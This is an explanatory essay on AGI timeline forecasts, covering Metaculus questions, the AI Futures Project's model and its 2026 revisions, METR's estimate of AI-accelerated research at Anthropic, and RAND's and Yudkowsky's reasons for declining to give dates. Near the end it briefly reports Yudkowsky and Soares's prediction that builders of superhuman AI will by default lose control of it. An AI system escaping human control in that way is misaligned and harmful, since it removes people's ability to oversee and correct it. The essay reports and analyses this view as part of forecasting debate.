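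General AI could in principle arrive before weakly general AI, because the harder checklist contains no video game and an AI could complete it before anyone had tested that AI on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The two forecasts also overlap, with a 25% chance of general AI by March 2028 and a 25% chance that weakly general AI arrives after November 2029. The harder checklist mainly adds the robot and a longer, more hostile Turing test, so much of the three-year gap probably reflects the difficulty of robotics. The gap is therefore weak evidence about the order in which AI will acquire intellectual abilities.

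Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is a separate question about the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence, roughly AI at least as good as the best humans in every domain. The median was 42.2 months in November 2024, 29.9 in July 2025 and 28.1 in late July 2026. The latest interquartile range runs from 8 months to almost ten years, and in July 2025 forecasters gave a 12% chance to a wait of more than 50 years. Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, posed a similar question about a superintelligent "oracle". Its median in October 2025 was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter than the main question's at the time. It makes sense that forecasters expect an oracle sooner, since it only has to answer questions.

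In July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI was September 2027. Adding the median gap of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This order is odd because an AI at least as good as the best humans in every domain would apparently arrive before one that could build a model car. The same calculation with the October 2025 medians put superintelligence almost three years ahead of general AI.

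Part of the explanation is that the medians of the two waits don't add up unless the waits rise and fall together. If they were unrelated, a rough calculation from the July quartiles would put the median for superintelligence around 2032, because a long delay at either stage is enough to make the total late. People who expect rapid progress at one stage usually expect it at the other, so these forecasts imply a median between 2030 and 2032. Only 357 people had answered the question about the wait, and they may expect faster progress than the other 1,500 or so. Some of them may also be picturing a superintelligence with no robot body, despite the question's wording.

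### Objections and replies

Critics disagree about whether the criteria are too hard or too easy. The robot requirement makes the harder checklist a poor guide to when AI could do remote jobs or scientific research. But none of the items tests whether an AI can carry out a long project or make a discovery, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most people's work. Sarma and colleagues consider the Metaculus bar lower than common definitions of AGI. The software designer Andy Matuschak thinks GPT-4 is already "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it did as well as a well-educated teenager on most short intellectual tasks.

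Defenders reply that the individual tasks matter less than the requirement that one system do all of them, because such a system could almost certainly do much else. This was a sensible test of generality in 2020, but it works less well now that general systems exist and an old video game may be the only requirement left to meet.

Metaculus rarely makes substantial changes to the criteria of an open question. It likens the criteria to a legal contract, since people have staked their scores on the existing wording and a new meaning could turn a good forecast into a bad one. Fixed wording also makes the 2020 and 2026 forecasts comparable, which is much of their value.

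The choice of forecasters may matter more than the wording of the question, since Metaculus probably attracts people who expect AGI soon. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters who considered nearly the same criteria gave about a 25% chance that they would be met by the middle of the century. LEAP's median of 2050 is twenty years later than the Metaculus date, though for a different definition. Manifold's copy of the question had an expected date of 2036, but this is a mean rather than a median, and only 23 people had traded on it.

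Metaculus defends its crowd by its record, since the combined forecast usually beats most of the individuals in it. It explains that individual errors cancel out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way", but a shared enthusiasm for AI would be that kind of bias. Forecasters can also see the current median before they enter their own forecasts, so their errors are not independent.

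Accurate forecasts of distant dates also earn very few points. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a score is averaged over a question's whole scheduled life, with zeros for the time before a person's first forecast and after the question resolves. The harder question is scheduled to run for 179 years, so someone who first forecast in December 2026 and was proved right in April 2030 would have scored for less than 2% of that time. The Baseline score, which compares a forecast with an even spread of probability over all the dates, is at most 183 on a date question, so even a perfect forecast would earn this person only about 3 Baseline points.

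The zeros for the time after resolution ensure that an honest forecast remains the best strategy. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the score covered only the time before resolution, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecast later, whatever they believed. With the zeros included, they have no incentive to give a false date for AGI, though they also have very little incentive to spend time working out a better one.

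## The AI Futures Project's model and its 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes the reasoning behind its forecasts as a computer model, whereas a Metaculus median shows only when a crowd expects AGI. Anyone can change the model's assumptions on the group's website to see how the dates move. The group released the model in December 2025 and revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. By August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved earlier by two years. The November revision was larger than the group's model had allowed for.

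### Three milestones in sequence

The group forecasts three levels of ability, two of which it defines by what an AI company would choose to do.

- Automated Coder (AC): the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
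- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, and so could automate all white-collar jobs.

The group uses "AGI" on its charts to mean TED-AI. The order of the three milestones follows almost by definition. A company that needed no human researchers would hardly need human programmers, and an AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would beat them at AI research too. The group's substantive forecasts are therefore the dates and the gaps between milestones. In August, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027 and he gave even odds of SAR before 2029, a gap of a little over a year.

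### How the model works

The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI with improvements in software. If a better algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled. Companies raise effective compute by buying more chips and by having researchers find better methods. The model's three stages describe how AI takes over the work of finding better methods.

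The model's first stage, coding, combines the work of human engineers and AI agents into a single amount of coding labour. As effective compute rises, the share of coding tasks AI can do grows along an S-shaped curve until AC arrives. The forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute AC requires, and much of their work in 2026 went into improving how they estimate it.

The next capability is research judgement, or "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. It matters because computing power for experiments is scarce, so even if AI engineers could write code for every idea, the company could test only some. The forecasters rate AI's taste against the range of human researchers. In August, Eli Lifland guessed that a top researcher's taste was worth four times a median researcher's, up from 3.7, and Brendan Halstead guessed 4.35. The model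 extends the same scale beyond the human range. One critic calculated that, at the older value of 3.7, an AI nine standard deviations above the human median would have research ideas 50 times better, but had no idea whether that was realistic.

In the last stage the two abilities feed back into progress. *Updates from METR report* by Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which a more capable AI supplies more research labour, increasing total research effort and producing a still more capable AI. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles research effort. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes three quarters as long. If it needs three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long, and the loop slows down unless more chips keep it going. Since August the model has also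 accounted for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better method, which makes very fast take-offs less likely.

### Measured and judged inputs

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Present time horizons and their past growth | METR's tests |
| AI company revenue | Reported figures |
| Future growth in computing power and staff | Data up to the present, then projection |
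| How much AI speeds up coding today | Staff surveys, one METR study and judgement |
| The horizon, speed-up or revenue at which AC arrives | Judgement |
| Whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last | Judgement |
| AI's research taste and how fast it improves | Judgement, with some early test results |

Even the time horizons depend partly on judgment. For the task set it introduced in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and it estimated the times for the rest.

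Inputs set by judgment can change the forecasts substantially. Before April, Kokotajlo thought AC would need an 80% time horizon of three years, while Lifland thought it would need 125 years, a difference of 5.4 doublings. Both assumed at the time that each doubling took 5.5 months. At that steady rate, 5.4 doublings would take about two and a half years, which is roughly the gap between their forecasts for AC.

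### December 2025 to August 2026

| Update | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's | Halstead's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The first version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

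The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the reversal, which took three months, to METR's improved task set and to new models staying on the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group saw the same change outside the benchmarks, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

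In April, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take 10.4 more doublings, which at four months each would finish in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's April median was more than a year earlier, so he must have assumed that the doublings would get faster.

By August the forecasters had lost confidence in time horizons as the main way to forecast when AC will arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other methods. One extrapolates company revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

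Kokotajlo was struck that all three routes gave him nearly the same date, although he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose all the inputs himself, and the group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland set his own dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes in it. The same adjustment had worked well with the previous model, which gave the end of 2028 for a similar milestone when he forecast 2030.

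From the August post on, all the dates were conditional on companies going as fast as the technology permits. Before that, some but not all of the forecasters had allowed for government intervention.

### Whether *AI 2027* named a median or a mode

Some readers saw the December forecast as a retreat. The scenario shows AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, and one reader told the group that they had lost some trust in it because of a four-year delay. Kokotajlo replied in the comments under the AI Futures Project's post that the authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. His was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

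A critic wrote that the authors had repeatedly called the scenario faster than their mode, which made it awkward to grade. One author corrected the critic, saying the scenario was faster than the authors' medians but close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028.

Another reader argued that if the authors wrote the story by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, the story's date would tend to be earlier than the most likely overall date. Suppose, for example, that three stages must follow one another, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking three. Choosing the most likely length for each stage gives a three-year story, but the chance that all three stages take one year is only 12.5%. The most likely total is five years, at 28.5%, and the median is also five years.

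The author answered that "mode" had meant only the most likely year for the milestone. The reader's point still applies, however, to any scenario written one step at a time. Anyone who takes *AI 2027* as a median forecast will judge it too harshly when events run behind it, and even those who take it as the authors' most likely story should still expect delays to accumulate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

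### Extrapolating "uplift minus one"

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help. The forecasters therefore subtract 1 to isolate AI's contribution, which they assume doubles at regular intervals. For illustration, the table below uses an uplift of 1.5 today, a doubling time of six months, and AC at an uplift of 17.

| Months from now | Uplift minus one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
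| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 18 | 4 | 5 |
| 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 30 | 16 | 17 |

Five doublings take 30 months. In general:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for "uplift minus one". Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. His overall median was half a year earlier, partly because the doublings speed up in the full model as AI automates more of the work.

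The advantage of using uplift instead of time horizons is that the forecast depends less on the level required for AC. Raising that level from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, adds only three and a half months, whereas the two men's horizon requirements had been years apart. The present uplift matters more. A METR study from February found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a present uplift of 1.1 and Kokotajlo's other inputs, AC would arrive in October 2029. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring AC forward to September 2027.

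### METR's November measurements

METR published two sets of results in November 2026. The second, on time horizons, came out on the 20th, after the AI Futures Project had revised its dates. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which was shorter than either Kokotajlo or Lifland had assumed in April. Public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

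The May result for the Mythos preview was an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since then, it would have been between 10 and 11 hours by 20 November, but this is an extrapolation across a change of tasks.

The results that changed the group's forecasts had come out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and took a small team eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team conducted about fifteen interviews and used internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

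METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but added that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

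The confidence interval does not account for uncertainty from the choice of method. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

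METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### From a doubled pace to a 2027 forecast

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Arithmetic gives about the same number. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9, and adding 80% of that to 1 gives 1.72. The same calculation with METR's all-company figure of 1.4 gives only 1.3.

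A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would require employees to work more than 1.7 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish. The new figure was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group had thought that events were behind the scenario.

It was also very unlikely under the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The forecasters tried several ways to estimate what the new evidence implied for SAR.

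| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | some time in 2027 |
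| Keep only the full model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates may be too late. The six dates are also not independent evidence, because nearly all depend on recent data from one company and several use METR's estimate directly.

The forecasters got the February date by running the model many times with different inputs and keeping the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In a typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, so little remained to automate. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later, because in most of the runs they had originally kept, the speed-up had grown faster than a rise from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold over those months.

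Filtering in this way takes the 1.7 as given, although it is a noisy estimate of a speed-up to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If, for illustration, the model had left a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, and METR's findings were ten times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one, the chance that it was real would be about 29%. Someone who trusted the model in August should therefore have suspected that the true figure was below 1.7. The forecasters could fairly answer that they had never trusted the model that much. In August, Lifland and Halstead had both widened or delayed their forecasts to allow for errors in it, and a surprise on this scale is also evidence that the model was wrong. They listed possible reasons for the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

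Their final forecasts rely on judgement as well as these methods. All the update's authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development by much. At 65%, the median for AGI as the group defines it also falls in 2027.

### The horizon objection

A physicist commenting on the December post argued that the model's assumption of ever-faster doublings was "unphysical". An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so an AI that could reliably complete ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. On this view, steady doubling is enough to reach that level because the time horizon never has to become infinite.

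Kokotajlo replied by comparing how people and AI improve with time on a task. An AI starts ahead because it knows more, but a person gains more from each extra hour and eventually overtakes it. The horizon is the point at which the person catches up. If AI ever gains as much from an extra hour as people do, people never catch up and the horizon has no limit. The physicist answered that both people and AI gain less from each additional hour, up to a ceiling. Kokotajlo agreed but thought the conclusion still held. He also called it reasonable to assume steady doubling with a lower requirement for AC, and the model has a setting for this.

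Another commenter pointed out that METR tests AI with fairly basic tools, and that better ones could let it complete much longer projects. The group replied that METR had since tried other tools, including Claude Code, and had become more confident in its results, but the group agreed that the concern might justify a somewhat lower requirement.

Ramez Naam's criticism concerns the horizon itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller gap. It estimates that horizons are only two or three times shorter on randomly chosen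 tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks, and around 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check.

These numbers are hard to reconcile, and part of the difference may come from the success rate and what each author counts as a task. They do support the group's August decision to rely less on horizons. Naam's criticism therefore weakens the December and April forecasts more than November's. It also weakens November's somewhat, because METR's acceleration estimate also depends largely on tasks with clear answers.

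### Self-reports and redactions

The uplift method also has a weakness, since much of its evidence comes from asking employees how much AI helps them. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

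The forecasters accept that employees probably overestimate the benefit, but reply that this distorts the growth rate only if the exaggeration is growing. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly in deference to other researchers' impressions. Even constant exaggeration would still distort the starting level, and by the formula above, an error there can move the date by a year or more.

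Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Research output did not necessarily grow as much, but under standard economic assumptions Kwa found that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when AI writes it. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

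Outsiders cannot fully check the November estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, and it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the full version, wrote that if each speed-up produces the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project's own argument is conditional on METR being right, and two of its extrapolations use uplift surveys and an automation chart that Anthropic itself had shared. Using these sources makes the forecast less dependent on a correct reading of the redacted evidence, but it still depends on Anthropic not describing itself too favorably.

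### Slower forecasts and the step after SAR

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also thought very fast progress possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been good arguments for expecting a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Instead, progress was only modestly faster than before. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, against about 210 historically, and none of the big new training runs had produced a very large jump. In 2026 he came to expect faster progress. He had expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be nearer twenty times as long.

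The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revision but not with its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people overreacted to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months.

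Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out *training* compute as the main cause, but a company that can run more experiments will also find improvements faster, whether people or AI design the experiments. If so, AI's share is smaller than 80%, and the 1.7 that the forecasters used in their model is too high.

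He also objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they doubt that this will quickly produce an AI that beats top lawyers, managers and biologists. Companies would still have to collect data in all those fields, where success is harder to define and check. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives such people no reason to change their minds about the other fields.

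Davidson similarly distinguishes between two conclusions, though he is more willing to revise his views on both. He considers the report strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence.

In the group's model, the same kind of progress that produces SAR continues until it produces TED-AI, with some manual adjustments. Halstead, for instance, set a minimum gap of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his August runs, to allow for delays the model might have missed. The 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 therefore depends on both an early SAR and a short gap after it, and METR's evidence is almost entirely about whether SAR will come early.

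## Forecasters who decline to name a date

The AI Futures Project gives a date for each milestone it defines. Other people follow the same evidence but decline to give dates, though they differ in what they withhold.

Some forecasters name a year but no month, like one who in 2025 gave 2028 for AGI. Omitting the month loses very little information. Metaculus displays its median for general AI to the day, but in July 2026 the middle half of that forecast spanned more than eight years.

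Others give a range without a central date. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA audience that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If "surprised" means about a 10% chance at each end, this is an ordinary 80% range. It could still prove right. A 2025 European policy assessment, which Sarma and colleagues cite, concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. Hardly any outcome would contradict this forecast, because "or earlier" removes the first limit and "plausibly" weakens the second.

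Sarma and colleagues at RAND give no date because they think today's forecasting methods are too immature to support one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, also usually declines to give one. He thinks hardly anyone can predict the timing of an invention more than a year or two ahead.

### RAND's reasons

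Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, crowd forecasts, trends and models, but offered no timeline of their own because "such precision would be misleading". They rated the general movement towards earlier dates and the growth in computing power and investment as robust signals, and any specific year as a weak one.

Part of their case concerns how AGI is defined. In wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. AI's uneven abilities make the problem worse. If a system outperforms people in 80% of domains, nobody can tell how near it is to AGI without knowing how hard the other 20% are. This is a good reason to reject a date for an undefined "AGI", but not a date for a stated test, which is what LEAP and Metaculus ask for. Sarma and colleagues accept that "every task at expert level" is a coherent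 target even if AI approaches it unevenly.

They also point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has never happened. In an analysis of 95 older predictions, those made by experts were indistinguishable from those made by non-experts and from those that had already failed. Skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over either. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of discussion. Forecasters should therefore spread their probability over more years. But they should still give probabilities, because anyone who plans without them is relying on judgement that is just as untested.

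The benchmarks that forecasters use to track progress are also flawed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the 90% of human experts. Later models clustered in the high 80s, so the test could no longer separate them. GPT-4 could also guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training. Because leaked questions inflate scores and a test at its ceiling hides further improvement, forecasts that extend benchmark trends are still usable but should have wider margins in both directions.

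Companies can also influence the tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. (Their own review isn't wholly independent, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text under human direction.)

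### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

A forecast can also affect when AGI arrives. Early dates attract money and talent, and late ones can make investors and governments complacent. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips. The industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

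If a forecast changes AGI's arrival date only gradually, the forecaster can allow for that effect. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in 2036, investors now expect it in 2040, and a trusted forecast brings it forward by 0.2 years for each year the forecast is earlier than 2040. AGI would then arrive about ten months early if the forecaster published 2036, but publishing 2035 would bring it forward by one year and make the forecast exactly right.

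An abrupt response to a forecast is harder to allow for. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2030 if nobody interferes, but the government will halt development until 2045 if the published forecast is earlier than 2032. No published date can then be correct, because any date before 2032 delays AGI until at least 2045, and any other date lets it arrive in 2030.

This is the only one of RAND's reasons that could undermine every unconditional date, and then only for a forecaster with enough influence to change policy. A conditional date such as "2030 if nobody intervenes" would still be correct. The AI Futures Project has stated its dates in this form since August 2026, and Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions because they help officials see what their choices would change. A research institute's refusal to name a date can also affect policy, since officials may take it as a sign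 that there is no hurry.

### Scenarios and triggers instead of a date

Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible futures instead of naming a date. They want governments to prepare for early AGI as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some investments, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For other investments, planners should decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. Security measures should respond to what AI can do inside the company that built it, while help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs have been measured, provided governments have already set up the means to deliver it.

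One suggested trigger is AI that can complete a software project of several weeks on its own. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, which is 1.6 doublings from the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, public models would reach 80 hours around May 2027, with a 50% success rate. But if horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks, as Redwood Research estimated, AI met this trigger some time ago.

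Sarma and colleagues expect disputes like this. They warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically, because thresholds are hard to specify and people argue about what it means when AI reaches one. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, but no single result changed policy much. They use "trigger" to mean only a signal for officials to reassess.

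Triggers don't remove the need for forecasts. A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, and judging that requires an estimate of the time between the trigger and the danger. The authors say that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence". But they also say that retraining schemes and benefit systems take years of legislative and administrative work, and that many of their recommendations would come too late if AGI arrives in the next few years. A government halfway through such a programme might finish in time if AGI arrives in 2030, but not if it arrives in 2027.

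### Why Yudkowsky expects no agreed warning

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long. He cites a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. He thinks a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no such signal for AGI, because people will be able to explain away every sign short of AGI itself.

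Yudkowsky also argues that experts are poor judges of how close an invention is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky thinks this is because "I don't see how to do this" feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before. The date also depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most experts aren't on that team.

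These examples show that confident late dates can be badly wrong, but they were selected, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that other people announced the same inventions decades too early. His better evidence comes from a conference panel that agreed AGI was far away. He asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. That question should be easy for people who can rule out AGI for decades, but the panelists were silent at first, and then two of them offered tentative answers.

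His forecast about public opinion has had mixed results. He expected disagreement to last until AGI arrived, and current forecasts still range from 2027 to after 2050. But he also thought it might not become respectable to say that AGI was ten years away until very shortly before it arrived. Heads of leading AI companies now say openly that it could arrive within a few years. It is too early to tell whether he was wrong about when the claim would become respectable or AGI is very close.

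A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 after any number of failures, even just before the roll that succeeds. A forecaster who says "twenty years" every year may therefore be reasoning correctly. The median wait is 14 rolls, with a 10th percentile of 3 and a 90th percentile of 45, even though the person rolling knows exactly how the die works. A wide forecast can therefore reflect chance in the process as well as ignorance of it. However, AI forecasters do seem to learn as they go, since their dates have moved much closer in the past five years.

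### Predicting the outcome but not the timing

Yudkowsky thinks that some events are predictable even when their dates are not. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he compares AGI with a pandemic. Even in October 2019, someone could have been confident that a serious pandemic would come eventually without being able to predict that one would start the next month. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, likewise makes its firm prediction about the outcome of AGI rather than its date. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's "one easy call" is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

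The two predictions are partly connected. An AI built in 2028 with current methods might turn out very differently from one built in 2060 after three more decades of safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their prediction covers any AI built before people know how to control it, so timing matters only relative to progress on safety. One commenter on the 2017 essay took this view, expecting no solution within fifty years and concluding that work should start immediately even if superhuman AI were certain to be a century away.

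An undated prediction is also hard to test. The AI company Mechanize, which says its critics think its work will destroy the world, answered the book with an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. A forecast of what will happen if someone builds superhuman AI can't be proved wrong until someone builds it. Yudkowsky asked the panel what they expect AI not to do in the next two years, and that question therefore applies to him and Soares as well.

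### The biological anchors forecast

Yudkowsky's fullest argument against naming dates concerns a forecast that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large funder. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, such as with the computing power of a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She then projected when a company could afford that much. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, reports in *Biological Anchors* that she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

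Yudkowsky replied that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar forecast in 1988, expecting human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. Yudkowsky also recalled an old joke that experts always put strong AI thirty years away, which was almost exactly Cotra's median.

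In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that Cotra's model got the growth in spending and the price of computing about right. Its large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year, mainly on the evidence of one paper, and which turned out to be about 200%. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input. Because of this and some smaller errors, the model predicted that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

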